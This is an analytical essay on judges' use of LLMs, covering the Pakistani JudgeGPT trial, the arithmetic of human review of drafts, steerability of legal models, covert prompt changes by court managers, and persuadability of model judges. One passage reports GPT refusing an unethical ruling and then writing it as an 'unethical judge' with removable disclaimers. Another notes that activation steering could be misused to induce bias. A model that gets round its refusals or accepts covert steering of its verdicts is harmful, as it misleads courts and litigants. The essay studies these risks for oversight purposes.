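The largest experiment on judges and LLMs took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built an assistant called JudgeGPT from OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to about 128,000 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes. Its answers have footnotes that link to the source passages. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on using it, including how to catch invented citations. Another 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

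Training greatly increased judges' use of JudgeGPT. Those assigned to the JudgeGPT course sent an average of about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those given access and the general course. To measure the effect on the courts, Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges in the first wave of trained users. They estimate that a district with the median share, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases per year, an increase of 6.3%.

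The available measures don't show that working faster reduced quality. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, but that result is too statistically fragile to support a strong conclusion. The researchers also had GPT compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. GPT picked the later opinion about 59% of the time for judges in the JudgeGPT course and 42% of the time for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who read a sample blind agreed with GPT's choices about as often as they agreed with each other.

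These results are encouraging about output and writing, but they are weaker evidence about whether the decisions were right. The appeals in the data go to other judges in the same trial courts, and reversals by the higher courts will take years to appear. Losing parties may also be less inclined to appeal a fluent, well-organised judgment, even if it is wrong.

The chat logs are more informative about control. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already settled the point and wanted the text written or edited. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges don't appear to use the tool as an autonomous decision-maker. That seems a fair description of the average prompt,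 but one in five is a lot of delegation in a scheme designed to leave the decision with the judge. The logs can't show what the judges did with the output, and some may have rewritten every line.

### Does the evidence on scores apply to drafts?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document drafting out of their review, and there are good reasons to doubt that its reassuring findings apply to drafting. A judge who discards a draft loses the hours it saved her, whereas ignoring a risk score loses her no time because she had to write the bail decision anyway. A score also leaves her to find her own reasons, while a draft comes with the facts selected and a complete argument that she has to take apart if she disagrees.

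A judge can't prove a score of "high risk" wrong in an individual case, since even a high-risk defendant may turn up to every hearing. An AI-written draft is easier to check in this respect, because she can identify a false quotation in about two minutes. But checking the quotations may leave her feeling that she has checked the whole draft.

Seeing any answer may also pull a judge towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Nielsen and colleagues cite the seven-country experiment *Judges in the Lab*, in which an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did. That comparison doesn't show a strong effect, because precedent barely affected the sentences at all. Nielsen and colleagues are more persuasive in suggesting that judges will turn to LLMs mostly in hard cases, as Newsom did with the trampoline, because they don't need help in easy ones. In hard cases,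 the model is more likely to fail and the judge is less able to tell.

My-side errors are another risk. In John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li's study of Shenzhen courts, cited by Nielsen and colleagues, judges decided the outcome first and then prompted an LLM to justify it. The LLM's arguments always supported the judge's decision, so judges could easily overlook mistakes in them. A risk score doesn't create this problem, because it doesn't change to suit the person reading it.

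### When review makes decisions worse

Having a judge review a model's drafts can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 5% wrong, which is 50 cases. The judge catches and corrects 40% of those errors, leaving 30. But she also overturns 3% of the 950 correct drafts, which adds 28.5 new errors on average. The court ends up with an average of 58.5 wrong decisions, an error rate of 5.85%, compared with 5% if it had published the drafts without review.

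In general, if the model's error rate is *e*, the judge catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct drafts, then:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

A judge's review improves accuracy only if it removes more errors than it adds. This requires *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the share of drafts the model gets wrong, *c* is the share of those the judge catches, and *w* is the share of good drafts she wrongly overturns. If *e* is 5% and *w* is 3%, she has to catch more than 57% of the bad drafts.

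If the model were worse and erred in 20% of cases, the same judge's review would lower the error rate to 14.4%. If it erred in only 1%, her review would raise the rate to about 3.6%. As models improve, a reviewer has to be better at telling their correct outputs from their incorrect ones to reduce errors further. A court that upgrades its model without changing its review could therefore end up with a review that adds more errors than it corrects.

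The example treats all errors as equal, but a judge who corrects wrongful imprisonments is probably worth having even if she introduces errors in a few parking disputes. It also assumes that each case has a right answer, which hard cases don't. Some of the judge's "errors" may also be deliberate. If the law as written requires dismissing the appeal of the tenant in hospital and the judge refuses, her refusal counts as an error.

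### Other reasons to want a human decider

If review doesn't always improve accuracy, the case for a human judge has to rest partly on something else, such as accountability. As a judge in the UK focus groups put it, judges are "personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name". A person who loses her home should be able to find out who made that decision and hold them to account. But holding judges responsible without giving them effective control mostly amounts to blaming them. If a judge has six minutes per draft and misses an error that would have taken an hour to find, naming her in the ruling gives the public someone to blame but doesn't fix the cause of the error. The argument therefore supports giving judges time to check drafts at least as much as it supports having them sign rulings.

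Another reason to keep a human judge is that a human can bend a bad rule, as in the case of the tenant in hospital. One of the UK judges said law is "a matter of practical reasoning". But a judge who can bend a bad rule can also bend a good one for a likeable defendant, as some in the war-crimes experiment appear to have done. Courts could leave bad rules for legislatures and appeals to fix, but that is too slow for the tenant, who needs an immediate answer.

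Some arguments concern respect for the person judged. UK judges said a trial can be cathartic because the loser can at least say that someone heard her out. One suggested that people might insist, as a matter of principle, that a human decide whether to take children from their families, even if AI "would do it better". In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas makes a related argument that the debate focuses too much on whether AI gets the right outputs and neglects the process. He argues that the process should offer explanations, someone answerable for the decision, and reciprocity between people who live under the same law.

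The best objection is that many people currently get no hearing at all. One of the UK judges mentioned 1.5 million small money claims a year, the vast majority of which never reach a judge. For a plumber owed £400, the realistic alternative to an AI decision may be writing off the money. Tasioulas himself accepts that process values don't exclude AI from every kind of case. Respect also depends on the judge listening, so a hearing would show little respect if the judge then signed a draft without reading it.

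### The syntax monster

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi makes an argument that would hold even if AI never made a mistake. He imagines a monster that can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. The monster rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the honest answer is that certain words tend to follow certain other words. This explains the ruling but gives Tom no reason to pay, so he could reasonably laugh and walk away.

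Afrouzi argues that a legal decision needs the right rationale as well as the right result. By a rationale he means reasons that at least aim to justify the decision and that the decision was actually based on. AI works by correlation, so however accurate it gets, it will have no such rationale. The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks an AI judge need only give persuasive reasons for its result, whether or not they led to it. Afrouzi answers that reasons added afterwards are not the basis of the decision. He adds that in many cases no outcome is clearly right beforehand, and the court's answer is acceptable partly because the court reached it by weighing reasons.

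The harder objection is that human judges may be no better. Afrouzi replies that this would discredit all judging rather than support the use of AI, and that humans do justify their decisions at the level of conscious reasoning. But if a decision needs to rest on its stated rationale, some decisions in the war-crimes experiment seem to fail too, since no judge there mentioned sympathy. His premise that AI lacks such a rationale is also partly a stipulation, since he sets aside any machine that has one as fiction. Researchers can at least try to test whether a given model's stated reasons produced its answer.

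His argument raises a problem for AI drafts. If the judge reviews the whole case afresh, he says, the draft is redundant, but if she does less, she may be too overworked or apathetic to resist simply affirming it. This dilemma seems too stark, because a judge who has read the file and made up her mind can still use a draft to save hours of typing, as Rodriguez does. She still has to do the thinking, so the more time a court claims to save, the more reason there is to ask whether the saving comes from typing or from thinking.

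### What UK judges would not hand over

The three UK focus groups, each an hour long, included five Supreme Court justices, one Court of Appeal judge, five High Court judges and one circuit judge. Their main reservation was about using AI for the "evaluative judgment that you ultimately make". Several also ruled out using it for fact-finding at trial, because that can depend on who is telling the truth. One struggled to see any role for AI in deciding whether someone goes to prison or loses their children.

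The judges were much more relaxed about using AI for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, extensions of time, or a version of a judgment written for a child. Some would gladly let AI set out the facts in an appeal, because the trial court has already found them. They also saw a use for AI in recommending sentences, to make them more consistent.

The boundary between what judges would and wouldn't delegate is blurry. One judge wanted AI to read the paperwork and offer a short summary and "suggestion of what the right answer is", which might save 10% of the judge's time. The AI would then be making a recommendation on the judgment that others called non-delegable. A sentencing recommendation also bears directly on who goes to prison. Presumably judges who want such recommendations trust themselves to disagree with them. The evidence on risk scores suggests that many would disagree, though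 not always in the right cases.

Participants also worried that judges could lose the ability to remain in control. A judge who reads only what AI has picked out won't come across the document that doesn't fit, as judges sometimes do when browsing a file. Junior judges who let AI generate model answers may not acquire the skills to criticise them. Another participant said that writing the difficult part of a judgment is how one thinks the result through. If that's true, a judge who hands over the draft can also give up some of the decision, even if she believes she has already made it.

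Twelve volunteers can't represent a judiciary, and senior judges are heavily overrepresented in this group. Only one of the twelve sits in the county court, where the backlog makes AI most tempting. UK Supreme Court justices, by contrast, write their own judgments and mostly enjoy doing so.

### Designs that help

The simplest safeguard is for the judge to form her own view before consulting AI. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel, a judge, warns that a tool can shape the analysis it was meant to support if the judge consults it before reading the record and hearing argument. The Shenzhen judges did decide first, but they risked overlooking errors that agreed with their decision. Deciding first protects the outcome from the AI but does much less to protect the reasons. One of the UK judges hoped that AI would counteract confirmation bias because it "doesn't know what you think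 the answer is", but that is true only until the judge tells it. Asking it for the strongest case against her decision would be better, though judges in Pakistan seldom used JudgeGPT to criticise their own reasoning.

Checking sources catches a different kind of mistake, errors in quotations and citations. Footnotes that open the cited passage, as in JudgeGPT, make it quick to verify a quotation, and Wingate has said that his order should have gone through a citation-checking tool. Neither the footnotes nor the tool would reveal that the letter about the damp was missing. Asking the parties to check the summary, as the arbitration association does, looks more promising for catching omissions, at least where both sides can read it critically.

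Courts can also try to improve the draft before the judge sees it. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, start from the premise that the human in the loop "can only do so much". They tested seven models on a small sample of 13 freedom-of-assembly cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Giving the models relevant passages from the court's own guide, or a structured map of its legal tests, brought their outcomes and reasons significantly closer to the court's. But by the arithmetic above, better drafts leave the reviewing judge with fewer errors to find and more correct work that a change could make worse.

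Nielsen and colleagues propose showing a judge several answers side by side, with the overlaps marked, so that she can see when the model's answers vary. An ordinary chat window shows only one answer, which hides that the model might have given a different one a moment later. They also suggest highlighting the important passages in the full text instead of summarizing it. A judge skimming the highlighted file could still miss the letter on page 212, but she would at least have it in front of her. They illustrate the approach with Newsom's queries, and it would need testing on judges with real caseloads.

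## Steerability: who can direct a legal model, and how far

Even a judge who checks every draft carefully is checking drafts shaped by the people who chose the model, wrote its standing instructions and decided which documents it would see. Steerability is how far those entitled to direct a model can change how it decides, in the way they intend. It differs from instability, a defect in which a model's verdicts change whenever anybody rewords the question.

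Computer scientists tend to use the word more loosely. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), it means a model's capacity to adhere to a broad range of goals that users specify, whether or not those users have any right to specify them. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) offers a way to measure it, for models that label content as safe or unsafe. The researchers keep the content fixed, change the written policy and count how many labels flip:

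flip rate = verdicts that change ÷ all cases

A court would need to measure accuracy under each instruction as well as the flip rate, because a high flip rate doesn't prove that the right verdicts changed. Suppose the legislature extends the deadline for tenants' appeals from 30 days to 40, and a court reruns 1,000 late appeals under the new instruction. Tenants filed 200 of them between day 31 and day 40. A model that now accepts only those 200 has a flip rate of 20%, but so does a model that accepts 200 others at random.

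### The law, the method and the weight of mercy

In the case of the tenant who missed her deadline while in hospital, the court has to tell the model which law applies, for example whether the deadline is 30 days or 40. It may also want to choose the method of interpretation, such as whether to read "file" by its ordinary meaning or according to the deadline's purpose. If the law leaves any discretion, the court also has to decide how much her illness should count.

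The applicable law looks easiest to steer, because a few words can change it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how far advocates can sway a model, includes a prompt template for asking how "a US court", "an English court" or "an Irish court" should decide. In the car-accident experiment, GPT-5 always followed the court's own rule, while GPT-4.1 ignored it. So courts can set the law this way with some models, but they have to check each one.

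Setting an interpretive method is harder, because the model applies one even when the court doesn't specify it. If a judge asks what a constitutional clause means, the model's answer will lean towards the text, the purpose, the history or some mixture, and she may not know which. Somebody still has to choose the method, even if they do so by leaving the model's default in place. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, argue that LLMs cannot eliminate the need for human judgment in constitutional law, and call this "the law of conservation of judgment".

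Steering how much weight a model gives to mercy is even harder, because it is a matter of degree. A court might want a hospital stay to excuse a one-day delay but not a year-long one.

### Four means of steering

The easiest way to steer a model is through its prompt. Most products combine what the user types with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the operator writes once and the software places before every conversation. Judges can read a prompt, and whoever controls it can undo a change in seconds. Prompts work best for rules that the model only has to apply, and less well against tendencies from training. Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, and *Steer Model beyond Assistant* describes a side effect: the model tends to revert to a generic, educated, accommodating assistant, whatever character the prompt describes. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama,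 Min and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the format of a question can change a model's reading of a legal text, so an instruction that passed its tests could stop working after a minor rewording.

Supplying documents mainly helps by giving a model information it lacks. For example, a model that has never encountered last month's appeal ruling can apply it once given the text. But supplying a document doesn't determine how much the model will rely on it. GPT-4o received a summary of the precedent in all 100 runs of the war-crimes appeal but followed it in only 61.

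Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it may change habits that a prompt can't, but it needs examples of the behaviour the court wants. Posner and Saran decided against it, partly because judges leave influences such as sympathy out of their written reasons, so published opinions are unlikely to teach a model when judges bend the law. They also saw no reason to expect training on one unusual case to carry over to others. Lawyers could dispute the choice of training data, base model, role of experts and test of success. Fine-tuning also alters millions of numbers, so a judge can't point to the part she objects to as she could with a sentence in a prompt.

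The last way to steer a model is to change its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. In a common version, researchers calculate the average difference between the activations for texts that show a trait and those for texts that lack it. They treat this difference as the trait's "direction" and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. This requires access to the model's internals, which a court that rents a closed commercial product doesn't have.

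The results of steering are also hard to predict. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), researchers produced 1.4 million steered texts covering 150 concepts and trained a classifier to predict, from the model's internal states at the start of a reply, whether the steering would work. On concepts it had not seen before, the classifier scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering gets worse as the goal becomes deeper and more specific. Its tests covered traits such as personality and language style, but "excuse a short delay if the landlord loses nothing by it" is also a deep and specific goal. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that steering can make a model less fluent on unrelated tasks, and warns that malicious users could use it to induce bias. Courts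 seem to have little reason to rely on the technique yet.

### Trying to make GPT-4o decide like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several times to steer GPT-4o with prompts, to bring its decisions in the war-crimes appeal closer to those of the federal judges. The average gap before these attempts was 21 percentage points.

Posner and Saran first asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 judges would affirm the conviction, instead of deciding the case itself, reasoning that LLMs are built to predict. It answered 18 (72%) in three of the four conditions and 17 (68%) in the other, while the real judges' rates ran from 40% to 100%. The average gap between GPT-4o and the judges grew slightly, to 23 percentage points. Posner and Saran suspect the same bias towards affirming as in its own decisions. The prompt's wording may also have contributed. Their article describes the 25 as US federal judges,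 but the prompt it reproduces asks about 25 judges of the tribunal's own Appeals Chamber. Even a correct answer to that question might not match the decisions of US judges who had an hour to consider the case.

The researchers then told the model to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, "as this is something that real judges often consider". The gap shrank to 18 points, the best result of any attempt, but the defendant's character still had no significant effect on the model's decisions. The gap shrank because the model stopped following precedent, which the judges had not followed either. A court that monitored only the average would have wrongly concluded that its instruction had worked.

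In its reasons, GPT-4o often acknowledged the likeable defendant's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. Two reworded prompts, one of them about remorse, made no significant difference. GPT-4o may still have been following the prompt, which didn't specify how much sympathy should count, or for what. A judge can obey an instruction to consider something and still find that it doesn't matter, and on a formalist view of this appeal that was the correct response.

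The third attempt used *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In it, five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate one of their party to survive. Given the article, GPT-4o predicted how each judge would decide the sympathetic defendant's appeal when precedent favoured conviction. It predicted that two would affirm, two reverse and one abstain. Posner and Saran found its labels for the judges' philosophies somewhat questionable but its predictions reasonable.

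GPT-4o then decided the same appeal itself, using each of the five philosophies in turn, and affirmed every time. Its realist opinion included the argument that a narrower rule would make it harder to prosecute people who enable war crimes from a distance. That is the sort of policy argument realists make, but it supported the same result the model had reached in every unsteered run.

Affirming as a realist is not in itself a mistake. Realism directs a judge to consider consequences but doesn't settle which matter most, and many realists would want a man who knowingly helped war criminals to stay convicted. But GPT-4o predicted that Fuller's pragmatist would reverse, then affirmed when told to be pragmatic itself. That contrast is better evidence of a mistake, because it shows that the model could describe a way of judging that it didn't apply.

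In their fourth attempt, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court's ruling was correct. They hoped this would reduce its tendency to affirm, and it did. The model followed precedent more closely than before. It also showed a significant sympathy effect (*p* = 0.012), the only one any of their prompts produced. They write that this brought the model "closer to judges in a critical way".

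However, the effect they describe is in the wrong direction. As a scholar, GPT-4o was more likely to endorse the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, whereas the judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same reversal, Posner and Saran wrote in a note that it contradicted the judges' behaviour and perhaps reflected noise. The same doubt seems to apply to the scholar result, especially as the average gap to the judges was 22 points, no smaller than at the start.

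In the final attempt, GPT-4o was told to imagine being a subject in a social science experiment, to test whether sympathy would have more effect when it wasn't acting as a judge. Precedent again had a strong effect and sympathy had none.

In their earlier working paper, Posner and Saran reported "no success" in making the model act more like human judges, and that still seems the fairer summary. They suspect that GPT-4o learned the official account of judging from so much text that prompts can't override it. But they tried these prompts on only one model, now old, and one case. They also point out that trivial changes of wording can alter a model's output, so some differences between attempts may have nothing to do with what the prompts asked for.

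### A switch where courts need a dial

Later work covers more models and more cases. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six experiments with short invented cases, covering about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models responded to instructions. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas the people balanced the two.

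The models in these experiments could thus be made to follow either law or justice, but not to balance the two, as most judges want to. A model following the law would dismiss the hospitalised tenant's appeal, while one following justice might excuse anyone whose circumstances were sympathetic enough. Supplying precedents had little effect. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict judges' decisions, made them somewhat less formalist. This was a larger effect than Posner and Saran achieved with the same two approaches, but the models remained far more rigid than the humans.

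A court could avoid the problem by turning the weight into a rule, such as "excuse a delay of up to 14 days if the tenant was in hospital on the deadline". Models are better at applying rules like that. But the people who wrote the rule have done the weighing in advance, and the rule doesn't cover a tenant who spent the month nursing her dying father. More rules would help with the cases that somebody foresees.

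### Predicting Supreme Court justices

A newer benchmark, LePhilBench, tests whether current models can use a judge's philosophy at all. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds it from US Supreme Court cases with exactly one opinion for the Court and one dissent, which answer the same yes-or-no question in opposite ways. The test set has 110 cases, made up of the five latest in which each of 11 justices wrote for the Court and the five latest in which each wrote the dissent.

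A law professor helped design fourteen dimensions of legal philosophy, each a choice between two rival views. One dimension is whether to read a law by its text or its purpose, and another is whether to apply rules strictly or consider practical consequences. Three annotators with legal training labelled every opinion on every dimension, choosing one of the two views or "hard to say". On average, two annotators agreed about 69% of the time, so the labels are partly subjective. The leading models agreed with the annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

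In the harder task, a model had to predict a justice's answer to the legal question in a new case. The model first labelled the justice's earlier opinions, and the researchers averaged these labels into a profile. The model then received the profile, the facts of the new case and the legal question, but not the justice's name. The table gives the average accuracy of ten models.

| | Justice wrote for the Court | Justice dissented | Overall |
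|---|---|---|---|
| Without a profile | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| With a profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |

The 50% in the first row follows from the design. Without a profile, the model gets the same information about the author of the Court's opinion and the author of the dissent, so its answer will be right for one and wrong for the other. The 90.9% is more informative because it shows that models without a profile almost always gave the Court's answer.

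Profiles raised the overall score by 11.7 points and improved every model's score. The models kept a gain of about 10 points when the researchers removed the dimension closest to political ideology, so the profiles contained more than party politics. But for justices who dissented, the models still gave the Court's answer about 59% of the time, which means they predicted dissents less accurately than chance. Overall scores also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 71.2%, while GPT-5.6-Luna scored 51.5%, barely above chance.

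The models may have remembered many of these cases. The Court decided all of them between 2005 and 2025, and its published opinions are probably in the training data, along with a great deal of commentary. Zheng and colleagues think the models without profiles mostly recalled the Court's answer. This seems right, since these questions divided the justices and nobody would expect to guess 91% of them correctly from a summary of the facts.

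Such recall would distort the results in both directions. It would pull every prediction towards the Court's answer, so the models might do better than 40.6% on dissenters in a new case. But a detailed profile might let a model identify the justice and recall that she dissented, which would make the profiles look more useful than they are. Zheng and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate memory from reasoning, and suggest testing models on unfamiliar cases.

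Even a perfect score at predicting justices' decisions would not show that a court could steer these models. A correct prediction matches the answer the justice gave, mistakes included, and can be checked against the record. A model deciding under an instruction has to use the chosen method to reach its own answer, often to a question that no court has settled. GPT-4o plausibly predicted the decisions of Fuller's judges but then failed to decide as instructed.

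Because prediction is the easier task, a court could ask a model how a judge who reads laws by their purpose would decide, and then adopt the prediction. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that this might make a rigid model slightly more flexible. But an accurate prediction of real judges includes their weaknesses. A model that predicted the war-crimes judges well would be lenient to the likeable defendant, which hardly any court would instruct it to be.

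### A model for each judge

In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) fine-tuned a separate model on each judge's own rulings instead of using profiles. They worked in Hebrew, which has less training material than English. Each model first learned to predict the next word in the judge's raw decisions, then trained on questions and answers generated from those decisions. This beat the other methods they tried on similarity of vocabulary, style and meaning. They describe the results as indistinguishable from the reasoning of human judges.

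A model could imitate a judge's writing style without reaching the decisions she would reach. It could reproduce her favourite phrases and her way of setting out a test, and still dismiss an appeal that she would have allowed. A similarity score might barely fall, because replacing "allowed" with "dismissed" changes only one word in a long text.

Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, tried fine-tuning a single model and naming the judge in the prompt. Many courts assign cases at random so that nobody can pick a lenient or strict judge for a particular defendant. If this method worked well, an administrator with access to the prompt could make that choice by changing the judge's name.

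### Who gets to steer

If these technical problems disappeared, a model would follow instructions equally well whoever gave them. Instructions reach it as text, whether they come from the judge, the company that sells the product, the justice ministry or a court manager with a backlog. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States, and treats governance as one of the conditions that determine whether AI's promise is realised. The article is not about the assistant of the same name that researchers gave to judges in Pakistan.

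The vendor has influence before anybody writes a prompt, because models differ in their defaults. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment, run with Matthew Krzus, that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise to keep or an option to perform or pay. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Every model correctly calculated the price at which breach became profitable, so arithmetic errors don't explain the difference. A court that bought one of these systems would also get its default position on this dispute.

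The same experiment shows that a steering prompt's effect can be unpredictable. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney made Claude Opus 4.1 recommend breach 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.0 points less often. Rizner works for Filevine, a legal technology company, and the questions concern advice to clients rather than judgments. But the results imply that a court couldn't move its instructions from one vendor's model to another's and expect the same effect.

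A ministry might want a model to favour the state. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested how strongly models endorsed actions that limit rights when prompts were framed around either government power or individual rights. Gemma 3 27B's answers shifted a lot between the two framings in English, Romanian and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the framing in English, but its answers varied much more in the other two languages. A Romanian court that relied on English safety tests could badly misjudge how easily a model would favour the state.

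Resistance to steering can also be a problem, because a resistant model may keep leanings that nobody chose. GPT-4o, for example, leans towards affirming convictions, though no legislature told it to. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports tests of 32 values on prompts about opinions and moral choices, with instructions graded from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects". Some models moved a lot and others very little. Benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare stayed close to their defaults even when the instruction was to reject them strongly. Many people would welcome that, but a defendant's victim may not, and judges must sometimes apply a harsh statute.

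A model's resistance to instructions also doesn't reliably protect anyone. When Posner and Saran asked GPT to decide a case unethically, it first objected at length, then played an "unethical judge" and surrounded its opinion with disclaimers, which anyone misusing the model could delete.

### One changed sentence

A housing court might use a model to draft rulings on 20,000 late appeals a year, with a system prompt that includes the sentence "Excuse the delay if the tenant had a good reason." A manager worried about the backlog might then add "and filed documents to prove it", which sounds like ordinary good practice.

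Suppose the model proposed excusing 50% of tenants before the change and 35% after it, with no tenant moving the other way. That is 3,000 more refusals a year, including the tenant who was in hospital, because she didn't keep her discharge letter. If the judges who review the drafts reverse a third of these refusals, 2,000 remain. One strict judge who hears 400 such appeals and applies the same test would refuse only 60 more people, and lawyers would soon learn that she was strict. The refusals drafted by the model are spread across many judges and each cites missing evidence, so an appeal court would see nothing unusual in any of them.

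Requiring documents might be a good idea, but in many legal systems the people who make procedural rules would have to propose the requirement publicly and let tenants' groups object. The manager only had to type a sentence into a text box. Individual judges could also have adopted the stricter test, but unevenly, and some would have refused. A model that consistently follows its instructions applies the manager's sentence to everyone at once.

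The court could have caught the change by running both versions of the prompt on the same 500 old files. About 75 drafts would have reached the opposite result, and a judge could have read those 75 in a few days. If no results had changed, the manager's change would not have affected the tenants, but the model might also fail to follow a statute if the legislature later required documents.

### Keeping the settings under the courts' control

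Courts need somewhere to run such tests. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, argue that judges' current AI options are unsatisfactory and propose a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for testing frontier models. Judges could use it to compare several models on the same files and see how each responds to a change in the applicable law or to a vaguer request for leniency. They would also depend less on vendors' accounts of how their products behave.

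A test environment protects a court only if judges use the version that passed. A vendor might replace the model while the prompt stays the same, and a newer model can do worse, as GPT-4.1 did on the car accident. Judicial control keeps the ministry away from the settings but doesn't determine who within the judiciary controls them. A chief justice who installed a favourite prompt in every judge's chambers would also be steering the model, and trial judges are supposed to be independent of senior judges as well as of the government.

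Software teams use version control, a system that records every change, who made it and when, and lets them restore an earlier version. A court could track its prompts and model versions this way and require a judge's approval for each change. For each case, it could also log the model, the full instructions, the supplied documents and the draft. The log has to include the draft because rerunning the model with the same settings may not reproduce it.

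These logs would record every question a judge typed, which could reveal which way she was leaning before she decided. A ministry or manager who could read them would gain a new way to pressure her. One solution is to keep the instructions and model versions open to inspection but seal the judge's queries unless an appeal court orders their release.

A court could publish the instructions it gives a model. Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose the models and prompts they use, and that parties who expect AI-assisted decisions consider agreeing on a "model of record" in advance. Publication would have let the tenants' lawyers find the manager's sentence within days. The main drawback is that lawyers would write their arguments to suit the prompt. They already do this with statutes and sentencing guidelines, and courts mostly welcome it because fitting the statute usually makes a legal argument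 better. But an argument written to suit the prompt might succeed only because certain phrases affect the model's output. Before publishing, a court could check for this in its test environment by rewording the arguments in old files and seeing whether the drafts change.

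## Undue influence on a model's verdict

Lawyers try to influence judges, and they should sometimes succeed. Both sides have a right to a hearing, which would be worthless if nothing they said could change the result. But a judge who always agrees with the better advocate isn't really deciding the case. If the tenant who missed her deadline loses because her landlord hired a more eloquent lawyer, the court has failed her, even if it listened to her patiently.

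Undue influence is a change in a verdict caused by something that should not matter in law, such as the order of the arguments. It differs from steering by people entitled to direct the model. An advocate's skill is a borderline case because a lawyer may win by finding a precedent that the other side missed, which probably improves the decision, or by writing better sentences, which doesn't.

### Four advocates and fifteen split decisions

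In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis measured how much a model's verdict depends on who wrote the arguments. They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, which they took as a sign that the case was hard.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case, 1,200 in all. In every trial, another model acted as judge. It read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and named the winner. The researchers ran 24,000 trials with 20 judge set-ups, arranged in ten pairs. The two set-ups in each pair differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering.

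Chance decided which advocate argued which side, so a judge that ignored the arguments would give each advocate about half the wins. Persuadability measures how far the results depart from that:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 70 of 100 trials and the other wins 30, persuadability is |70 − 30| ÷ 200 = 0.2. The score ranges from 0 to 0.5, and a score of 0.5 means the same advocate always wins. Adding the score to 0.5 gives the better advocate's win rate, which is 70% in this example.

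Averaged over all pairs of advocates, persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the better advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. Depending on the judge, the strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of trials against the weakest. These two were usually GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, respectively. All these effects were statistically significant. The lowest averages slightly overstate persuasion, because the formula also counts gaps between advocates that arise by chance. A judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 on average over 100 trials, not 0.

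Advocates may well be mismatched in practice, with a landlord's lawyer using the latest model and the tenant relying on an old, free one. With DeepSeek's chat model, the most easily swayed judge, a party with the weakest advocate would win roughly one case in ten against a party with the strongest, on the same facts.

### Two ways to get a low score

A judge model can get a low score for two opposite reasons, and the formula can't distinguish between them. The model may form its own view of the case and keep to it whoever is arguing. Or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one, so that each advocate wins about half the time by chance.

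Suttle and Lillis therefore ran another test with only one advocate. Each judge model first decided the case without any arguments. It then received the facts again with an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had rejected. A model with a firm view should usually repeat its decision, but one that can't weigh arguments will often change its decision because it has no opposing argument for comparison.

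The table shows five of the 20 set-ups. The first two columns of figures come from the main experiment, in which the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the two later tests.

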